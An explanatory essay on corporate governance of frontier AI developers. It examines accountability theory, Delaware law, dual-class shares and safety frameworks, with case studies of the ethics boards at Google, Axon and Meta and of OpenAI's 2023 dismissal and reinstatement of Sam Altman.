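# Whether ethics boards, shareholders and regulators can hold frontier AI developers to account

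## What holding a company to account requires, and two ways it can fail

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. On paper, it answers to its board of directors, any ethics or safety committee it has set up, its shareholders, and the governments of the places where it does business. It is less clear how well they can hold it to account in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public under an arrangement that lets a trust appoint most of its directors while the founders keep a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters. The question for both companies, as Stokel-Walker (2026) put it in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, is who gets to say no when commercial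 interests and a stated mission collide.

### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens's paper on the European Union, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the loose sense in which "accountability" is often used, as praise for openness or good conduct, and it can be checked against the facts. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. At an AI company, the actor might be the chief executive, the board or the whole firm, and the forum might be a safety committee, a shareholders' meeting or a regulator.

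Publishing information does not meet this definition, because no particular body has to read it, ask about it or judge it. Scholars have disagreed over whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens held that it should, but that consequences need only be possible, even if no one imposes them. Without that possibility, the actor is only providing information. Consequences can be informal, such as public disgrace, and can include a veto over the actor's decision. Someone other than the forum can also impose them. An audit office, for example, exposes waste but usually has to leave it to parliament to act. A safety committee that may only advise the board is in a similar position, because its influence depends on what the board does with the advice.

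In a large organisation many people contribute to a decision, and outsiders may struggle to find out who was responsible for it. A forum can hold the organisation responsible, or its head, or each person for their own part. The choice matters for companies because a fine comes out of the shareholders' money, while a dismissal penalises the executive who made the decision.

### Directors, shareholders and votes

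The basic rules on who runs a company come from the jurisdiction where it incorporates, which for large American companies is often Delaware. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the business or directs those who do. The board hires and fires the chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove them, normally without giving a reason. Directors also owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and with care, but the courts enforce it with restraint. Under the "business judgment rule", which Delaware calls the centrepiece of its company law, a court will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflicting interest and they act in good faith and with due care. Courts generally step in over carelessness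 only when it amounts to gross negligence. Directors may not break the law for profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that the company obeys it. But where no law forbids the release of a risky AI model, a board that has looked into the matter honestly and goes ahead is unlikely to lose a shareholder lawsuit over it.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm both take this form. Under the relevant chapter of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Those people cannot sue to enforce this requirement, because under the same chapter directors owe them no duty. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they must together hold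 at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At an unlisted company worth $100 billion, the plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock, so a stock market listing would greatly increase the number of potential plaintiffs. They would still have to show that the directors decided without informing themselves, had a personal interest, or made a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its charter or bylaws provide otherwise. The board chooses the objectives and standards used in the report.

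The form mainly gives directors permission. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers when it designed its governance, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as allowing a board to pursue profit and mission at the same time. This gives a board legal cover if it wants to give up revenue for safety, but it is hard to compel an unwilling board to do so.

Votes need not be proportional to ownership. With multi-class shares, some shares carry more votes than others, or none. In an example from the OECD, one group holds 100 shares with ten votes each and everyone else holds 900 shares with one vote each. The first group owns 10% of the company and casts 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or about 53%. A majority of votes elects and removes directors, so a founder in that position picks the board that is supposed to supervise the founder. When SpaceX listed in June 2026,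 Elon Musk had about 42% of the economic interest and more than 80% of the votes, according to Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*. They put the share of US firms going public with unequal votes at about 35% in 2025, up from about 10% in 2000, and found that the recent listings of this kind were concentrated in founder-led technology firms. A founder can also sell most of a stake without losing control. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small Minority Controllers*, found that at over 80% of the dual-class companies they examined, the controller could go below 10% of the equity and still keep control.

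Investors have long argued over whether this is bad. The Star's *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) quotes a long-standing opponent, the Council of Institutional Investors, warning that a "founder-knows-best approach can entrench management". Defenders answer that a founder's long-term vision is part of what investors are paying for. Some companies compromise with a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a set number of years or when the founder leaves. Adams and Ferreira consider the evidence on company value inconclusive, and they find no sign that chief executives of dual-class firms stay in office longer than others. But that research is about how investors fare, not whether outside shareholders could outvote a controlling founder who was taking risks with other people's safety. That depends on how the votes are divided, and at SpaceX outside shareholders had too few.

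### Safety frameworks, and why AI developers may be harder to check

Legislators have begun to define frontier developers by scale. The law in California (2025) covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier obligations on developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

Much of what these companies have promised about dangerous models is in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Typically the company names a threshold, such as the point at which a model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, and commits to certain safeguards before it releases a model that crosses it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such a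 policy. Nine of the policies contain conditions for halting a release, eight contain conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for updates to the policy itself. Companies do make such updates, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a smaller developer, scored lowest, at 8%. Most of the companies had written "may consider" or "as appropriate" where an outsider would most want a firm promise, such as on pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. The scores apply to the documents, and a company may do more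 or less than it has written down. Anthropic has since replaced its framework. Still, if a policy doesn't make clear what the company will do, readers can't check later whether the company followed it.

The usual checks may also work less well on AI developers than on other firms. Much of what an overseer needs to know is secret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), information about AI products remains largely proprietary, and commercial considerations often make it difficult for developers to share how they build their models and assess the risks. Capabilities can improve fast and unpredictably, possibly before adequate safeguards exist, while a board may meet only a few times a year and a legislature can take several years to pass a law. Competition also discourages restraint, since a company that holds a model back may lose ground to a rival that does not. Stelling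 and colleagues add that several companies measure the risk of their models relative to competitors' models, which could let standards decline across the industry without any one company appearing to fall behind.

Shareholders can use votes and lawsuits to protect their own money, but a model that helps someone release a pathogen would harm people who hold no shares and never dealt with the company. Such harm might also be irreversible, which is a problem for accountability in Bovens's sense, because the actor gives its account after the fact. Aviation and other dangerous industries developed their safety practices partly by learning from accidents, and a large enough catastrophe may leave no chance to learn.

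Secrecy, competition and harm to bystanders also occur in other industries, which have outside rules to deal with them. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders believed the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies did not yet limit AI companies. California and the European Union have since passed laws, so that is less true now.

### Gaming and dissolving

A check can satisfy every part of Bovens's definition on paper and still restrain nobody.

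Gaming means meeting the wording of a requirement while defeating its purpose. Suppose a company promises that an outside panel will review each new model before release. It sends the panel nine hundred pages of test results on a Friday evening and releases the model on Monday morning. The company has technically kept its promise, but the panel had too little time to review the results properly.

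Dissolving means removing a check by abolishing it, amending it, replacing its members or ignoring it without consequences. Suppose the panel has a veto and uses it. A week later the board rewrites the panel's charter so that its votes are advisory, lets two members' terms run out, and puts the model on sale.

Better drafting helps against gaming, since the company could have promised the panel thirty days and access to the model itself. But it would not have stopped the board that rewrote the charter. Protecting a check from being dissolved usually means giving the power to change it to someone the company does not control. The risk is that overseers whom nobody can remove may be wrong, captured or bad at the job, with no one able to hold them to account.

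It is also not always obvious when a company has removed a check. A company may have good reasons to change rules it wrote for last year's models. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that seemed to have weakened between versions of a framework. They point out that an outsider cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat without a log of the changes and the reasons for them.

### Five questions for any check

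The same five questions can be asked about every company, and the answers largely determine how vulnerable a check is to being gamed or dissolved.

1. Who appoints the overseers? An executive who chooses the members of a committee can choose agreeable ones, and members who hope for another term have a reason to stay agreeable.
2. What do they get to know? Overseers who see only what management sends them are easy to game. Outsiders are worse off still. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to make so little public.
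3. What can they stop? The right to comment on a release, the right to delay it and the right to forbid it are very different powers. Where the harm might be irreversible, only the power to delay or forbid comes in time.
4. Who can remove the overseers or change their powers? Bovens's definition leaves this open, and a committee that the chief executive could abolish tomorrow may still count as a forum today.
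5. What does defiance cost? A company that overrides its overseers may face a fine, a lawsuit, resignations, bad press or nothing at all. The cost has to be set against what the company stands to earn by going ahead, and it matters whether the firm pays or the person who decided.

All five concern powers and procedures, and people disagree about how far those can go. One view is that a well-designed check works regardless of who is in charge, because overseers with independence, information and a real sanction make complying the better option for the company. The other is that somebody still has to use those powers when they stand to lose by it, so no formal mechanism works unless the people involved are committed to something beyond the firm. That could be the general public, God or their own conscience, all of which Bovens (2005) counts as possible forums.

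## Ethics boards at Google, Axon and Meta

The mildest check a company can set up for itself is an ethics board, usually made up of outsiders, which advises it on whether a product or policy is right. The company generally decides who sits on the board, what it sees and how much its opinion counts. Google, Meta and Axon, an American maker of police equipment, have each created one. Google's had no stated powers. Axon's could not block a product either, but the company had promised in writing to inform and consult it. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company, though only on individual posts. The Axon and Meta cases show how companies respond when advisers they chose object to their plans or decisions. They don't show directly how a frontier AI developer would treat a board that objected to a dangerous model, because Axon is not such a developer and Meta's board deals with content moderation.

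### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The eight members included a privacy economist, a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state and the head of a drone company. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), they would consider some of the hardest questions arising under its AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Google did not promise to show the council particular products, respond to its advice or wait for that advice before acting. When the council ended, VentureBeat noted that it did not appear to have had any binding power.

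The council collapsed over the membership of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter calling for her removal, citing views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) credits the letter to 2,476 staff. Another member, the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, had already turned down his seat. On 4 April Google ended the council before it had held a formal meeting, writing that it "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment.

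Google dropped all eight council members after staff asked it to drop one, which is a sign of how much influence the staff had. Tens of thousands of Google employees had walked out the year before, and staff protests had also led Google to give up a Pentagon contract. VentureBeat suggested that the company may have feared another such campaign. In Bovens's terms the staff were a working forum, since they could judge the company and impose consequences on it, while the council never got to question it. But the staff had wanted a council with people from vulnerable communities at the centre of decisions, and Google ended up with no council.

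The quick closure also shows how weak the council was. Google didn't need anyone outside the company to agree to the closure, and it didn't have to honour any terms of office for the members. It ended the council in nine days because of a row over membership, and it could have done the same after unwelcome advice.

MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected the views of a dozen experts, who disagreed about what had gone wrong. Some blamed the selection of members. Ellen Pao, who founded the diversity group Project Include, thought Google had made a huge mistake by not telling members whom they would be working with. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that change so quickly. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a body with the authority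 to reject projects. Google could have fixed the membership and the timetable without giving up any control. A more carefully chosen council would probably have survived until its first meeting, but Google could still have ignored its advice.

### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon makes the Taser, a weapon that disables people with electric shocks, and most of the body cameras that American police wear. It set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how it worked. The board's job was to advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products". Axon picked the first members, who included lawyers, technologists and former police chiefs. The board then suggested and ratified later ones. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon approached declined to join. Members could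 accept $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, ran the agenda.

Axon's board had much better access to information than Google had promised its council. Axon agreed to operating principles that required it to involve the board at the earliest stages of a product. Members signed confidentiality agreements, but these let them speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public. In its first year the board got all the information it asked for. It still had problems. For example, Axon filled meetings with presentations, and the board heard about one product only shortly before it had to discuss it. Axon responded by sending material in advance.

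Axon also took some of its board's advice. In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, partly because it made more mistakes with women and people of colour. The board asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching, and Axon agreed to keep the technology off its cameras. This was a smaller concession than it sounds, because Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product. But the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with other changes. Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media and promoted legislation to control licence plate readers.

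The harder case began in 2021, when Axon told the board that it planned to put a Taser on a drone. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the account of the members who later resigned. The board spent a year on the plan and considered only the use it found most persuasive. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so police facing an armed person often use a gun instead, and a drone might let them avoid that. The board designed a trial with every safeguard it could think of. A human would decide on each shot, a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon, elected lawmakers would have to authorise its use, and the public could see footage of each incident.

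Then it voted eight to four against running even that trial. The four in favour pointed out that American police shoot and kill over a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. The majority accepted that the drone might save lives, but objected that the safeguards relied on police departments to enforce their own rules. There are about 18,000 such agencies, their quality varies widely, and officers who break the rules rarely face personal consequences.

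Less than three weeks later, before the board had explained its reasoning to the company, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones after all, for use in schools. A gunman had just killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never evaluated armed drones in schools. According to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022), the board's members had about 48 hours' notice, and Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired it, repeatedly urged the company to hold off. Axon's press release mentioned the board's earlier opposition about 1,200 words in.

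Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, said he was "done waiting for politicians" to stop school shootings and had gone public to widen the discussion. He also defended the board's lack of power. He wrote that the board was meant to bring views sceptical of the police into a company that makes tools for police. If it had governing rights, he argued, Axon would have to balance it with people more favourable to policing, and it would lose the perspective that made it useful. This is a serious argument against giving a panel of critics a veto over products, but it does not explain why the critics should get only two days to respond.

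On 6 June nine of the twelve members resigned. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but would not accept the company bypassing its commitment to consult them. Axon then paused the project, as Associated Press' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported. The resignations stopped the project for a time, which a year of study and a clear vote had not done. But the members could not use the same tactic again, and the board disbanded after they left.

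### What Axon did afterwards

The pause did not lead to a lasting change of direction. In September 2022 Axon created the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon calls it independent, but The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that an Axon executive vice president led it, and that the old board's reports had disappeared from the company's website. The council reviews "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. The council had published no reports on the site when The Markup looked in 2023, though Axon has since posted one for that year. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and military use. Axon said at the time that it had no armed drone for sale and was still exploring the idea.

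Axon has also returned to its school plan. In October 2025 its president, Josh Isner, described Taser drones that would sit on school rooftops, fly autonomously to a gunman and engage with the help of targeting software, according to TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *Axon president Josh Isner on AI powered policing* (2025). If the summary is right, the plan now comes close to a weapon that fires without a human decision each time, which all twelve members of the old board had ruled out.

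Face recognition also returned in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon cameras. The Associated Press reported that about 50 officers took part and that the software looked for some 7,000 people on two watch lists. The officers did not see the matches, which trained staff reviewed later. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) argued that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019 and that the test was research, not a product launch. He added that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" its new council.

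Ending the pause did not in itself break a promise, because the board had objected to face recognition as it stood in 2019 and left open whether better technology could change the answer. But Axon decided for itself whether the technology had improved enough. Friedman told the Associated Press that the company should disclose its evaluations. Axon conceded that distance, lighting and camera angle can still make the systems less accurate for people with darker skin. The Edmonton trial had a fault that stopped the matching for a week, and the police are due to report on the trial before they go further, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that the police had no approval for the trial. The police replied that they had to submit a privacy assessment but did not need permission.

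Axon's accounts show no clear sign that losing its ethics board drove customers away. Its revenue rose from $1.2 billion in 2022 to $2.8 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), which also lists the new council among the company's advisory boards.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, tried to answer the obvious objections to such boards when it set up its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020. The board reviews decisions on whether to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram. In 2019 the company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust that pays the board's members and staff, and in 2022 it added $150 million. Meta therefore cannot cut members' pay after a ruling it dislikes. Trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for how the member decided a case. However, the money will eventually run out, and the board will then depend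 on Meta for more.

Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, but Meta only has to consider the advice and reply publicly. In 2023, for example, the board ruled that Meta should have taken down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta removed it. The board also recommended the more confrontational step of suspending his accounts for six months, which Meta refused to do.

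Meta has nevertheless taken much of the board's advice. In 2024, for example, it began to label AI-generated content more widely after the board had criticised its rules on manipulated media as incoherent. By the board's own count, Meta has carried out, partly carried out or begun work on roughly three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That figure includes unfinished work and gives a small clarification of the rules the same weight as a change that loses the company money or political favour. Still, the record is much better than critics of voluntary boards would predict. Meta's duty to reply in public probably helps, since it makes each refusal visible.

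The board is less able to obtain information. In its best-known case, on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in January 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven. The board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not leave it open-ended, and Facebook then set it at two years. Later in 2021 the board said the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. The board learned the scale of the programme from press reports based on leaked documents.

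On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct. These were among the largest changes to Meta's moderation since the Oversight Board began work, but the board could only advise on them and had no power to block or delay them. It initially welcomed the review of fact-checking. In April, in its first rulings that took account of the new rules, it found that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure, and it called on the company to assess their effects on human rights. Later that year, having already decided to use the notes, Meta asked the board which countries to leave out if it extended them beyond the United States.

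### Ethics washing and the design of better boards

Critics usually accuse such boards of ethics washing, in which a company uses ethics to look responsible or fend off regulation without changing what it does. Ben Wagner, a technology policy researcher who helped to popularise the term, applied it to Google's council. In an interview for O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, he described the practice as "using ethics as a tool to reach an end, like avoiding regulation". Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve on the council, did not believe it was for show, and thought Google had a practical interest in proving that it had tried to build its products properly. The council never met, so nobody can know which of them was right.

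Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, accepts much of this criticism, but in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) she argues that critics who dismiss all talk of ethics as corporate cover confuse moral reasoning with how companies use it. The record of Axon's board supports her distinction. The board's members reasoned carefully about a difficult question, disagreed, and published arguments that any police force or legislature can now use. Between 2019 and 2022 they also changed some of what Axon did, and the company backed legislation on licence plate readers rather than using ethics to escape the law. The charge of ethics washing fits Axon better after 2022, when it could cite a more limited council in support of a face recognition trial that outsiders had little means of judging.

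Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier are more practical in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023). They treat the earlier failures as a reason to design boards better, and set out five choices a company has to make: what the board is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it needs. The paper offers options rather than a single blueprint. It is useful because it separates features that people often lump together as "independence", since a board can have distinguished members but no powers, or secure funding but a very narrow remit.

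The three boards differed on most of these points, as the five questions from the previous section bring out.

| | Google's council (2019) | Axon's board (2018–2022) | Meta's Oversight Board (since 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseers? | Google | Axon at first; later the board suggested and ratified members | Meta chose the first co-chairs and picked other early members with them; trustees now appoint people the board selects |
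| What do they get to know? | Google made no specific promise | Almost everything they asked for in the first year; two days' notice of the school drone plan | What Meta supplies, with some refusals |
| What can they stop? | Nothing | Nothing | Meta's decisions on individual posts |
| Who can remove them or change their powers? | Google | Axon, which replaced the board after most members resigned | Trustees can remove members for misconduct; a change to the charter needs the trustees, the board and Meta to agree |
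| What does defiance cost? | The council gave no advice to defy | Nine resignations, bad press and a paused project | Public criticism from the board and the press |

Better design clearly made a difference. Meta cannot dissolve its Oversight Board as Google dissolved its council, at least not quickly, and it obeys rulings that it would not have made itself. But the board's strongest power, to make binding rulings, covers the decisions that matter least to the company. In a typical year the board rules on a few dozen of several hundred thousand appeals, and losing one has little effect on Meta. The board has no say over which AI models Meta trains or releases. A company that writes its own board's charter can make decisions binding where losing would do it little harm and advisory everywhere else. Schuett and his co-authors' list of design choices cannot prevent this, because the company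 makes those choices.

Axon could have given its board more than a two-day warning without giving it a veto. It could have signed a contract with the Policing Project that required it to wait sixty days after giving notice of any new weapon, and to publish the board's opinion alongside its own announcement. This would have answered Smith's objection, since the critics on the board would not have governed the company. Someone outside Axon could also have enforced the contract. But Axon could still have built the drone after the sixty days. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine to resign, told The Markup that ethics is good but that "law needs to be a backstop", because law is where a society decides what it forbids.

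## OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023

Unlike the advisers at Google and Axon, who could only give opinions, OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive. It had no duty to make money for anyone, and no investor could vote it out. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but within five days most of the directors had agreed to leave and he was set to return.

### A board without shareholders

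OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a "capped-profit" company that could give investors and employees a stake in future profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in (OpenAI, 2019), and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's charter came before their returns, even if that cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those directors could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.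 After that decision, Microsoft, the largest investor, would lose its licences to OpenAI's technology, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*.

A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its directors, so OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. Their legal duties were to the charity's purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce such duties. OpenAI kept this arrangement until October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control.

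### From the dismissal to the return

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, its chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

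On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. The announcement gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) repeats Brockman's account that Murati was the only member of management who had known in advance. Brockman resigned the same day.

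By Saturday investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever later confirmed in court that the directors had also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was "not excited" by the idea.

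On Monday Microsoft said that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. OpenAI's staff then published a letter to the board. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and that they might resign and join it unless the directors reinstated the two men and stepped down. Tech Monitor reported at first that 505 of about 700 employees had signed. By the end of the day 747 of 770 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

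Many of the staff also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, investors led by Thrive Capital were close to buying employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. After Altman returned, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the sale was back on track and that investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock.

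Late on Tuesday the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive, and a new board took over, chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. It also included Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only old director to stay. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first. Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) reported that Microsoft, which previously had no seat, gained a non-voting one.

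The old board's decision was legally sound, and no court or investor had overruled it. The directors could have kept their seats, though at a company with hardly any staff. The board failed as a check because most directors gave up their seats under pressure from people who had no formal authority over them.

### The outside review and the testimony

In December the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, they concluded that the announcement of 17 November had stated the board's reasons accurately. They attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the board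 had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not oblige it to remove him. They also found that the board had acted in haste, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

OpenAI did not publish the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. The lawyers worked for a board formed under the deal that brought Altman back. But the summary accepts that the old board was honest about its reasons, so it does not simply take Altman's side. After receiving the findings, the new board expressed full confidence in Altman. He rejoined the board, and three new directors joined with him.

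Toner and McCauley have stood by their decision. In a May 2024 article for The Economist, they argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and that governments must regulate them, as Business Insider reported. In 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit purpose, Sutskever testified that he had for at least a year considered removing Altman. At the board's request, he had written a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

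Toner testified by video that there had been "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal. She described a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty and "his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that OpenAI's structure worked only if its leaders kept the board informed.

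Murati, who had not been on the board, gave the example of a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo. She said Altman had told her that, according to OpenAI's legal department, the model did not need to go before the company's internal safety board. Asked under oath whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and found that his account did not match Altman's.

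Altman rejected these descriptions and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He described the dismissal as an "incredible betrayal" for which the board had given him little justification, according to Quartz (2026). The witnesses against him were not all neutral. Sutskever, for example, now runs a competing company. Still, four senior people who had worked with Altman in different roles made much the same complaint under oath, and it matches the reason the board gave the day it dismissed him.

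### A board that controlled the company but not its staff or computers

The board may have lost because it controlled OpenAI as a legal entity but not the staff, funding and servers that made it valuable. Employees could leave, and Microsoft ran the servers. Microsoft had also invested $13 billion, much of it believed to be in computing credits. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off.

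The chapter's title comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies to shed their social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it plans to save money by polluting. Even small shareholders who would prefer the company to stay clean have little reason to refuse the money, because their own decision will not settle the outcome. Directors who want to keep control may start polluting before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales suggest protecting the mission by taking power away from ordinary shareholders, for instance with a board like a charitable foundation's.

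OpenAI already had such a board, but the Harvard chapter argues that it guarded against the wrong people. In the chapter's account, the danger came from "superstakeholders", who have a large stake in future profits and also supply something the company cannot do without. At OpenAI these were the staff and Microsoft. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell or complain, but OpenAI would not have survived if nearly all its staff had left for Microsoft, its main supplier. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) makes a similar point. As Matteo Gatti puts it in a review of the article for Jotwell, Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders by hiring Altman and his team.

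This explains very well why the board gave way. It is less certain that the staff acted out of greed, and the Harvard chapter describes its account as partly speculation. The share sale gave employees a strong financial reason to want Altman back, but they had other reasons too. According to a press report carried by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, told the court that she signed the letter because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever said that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. He also had a financial reason to save it, since he held a stake in OpenAI that was worth about $7 billion by the time he testified.

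If this explanation is right, other AI developers' boards are vulnerable too, however well their charters protect them from investors. Anthropic also pays its staff partly in shares and has taken large investments from Google and Amazon. The Harvard chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, but someone would have to measure safety, and a danger might appear only years after the employees received the shares. A company could instead pay staff in cash raised through bonds that cost it more if it abandons its mission, but there may not be enough investors willing to buy them. A board could also ask its computing supplier to guarantee service whoever runs the company, but this would not prevent several hundred engineers from leaving.

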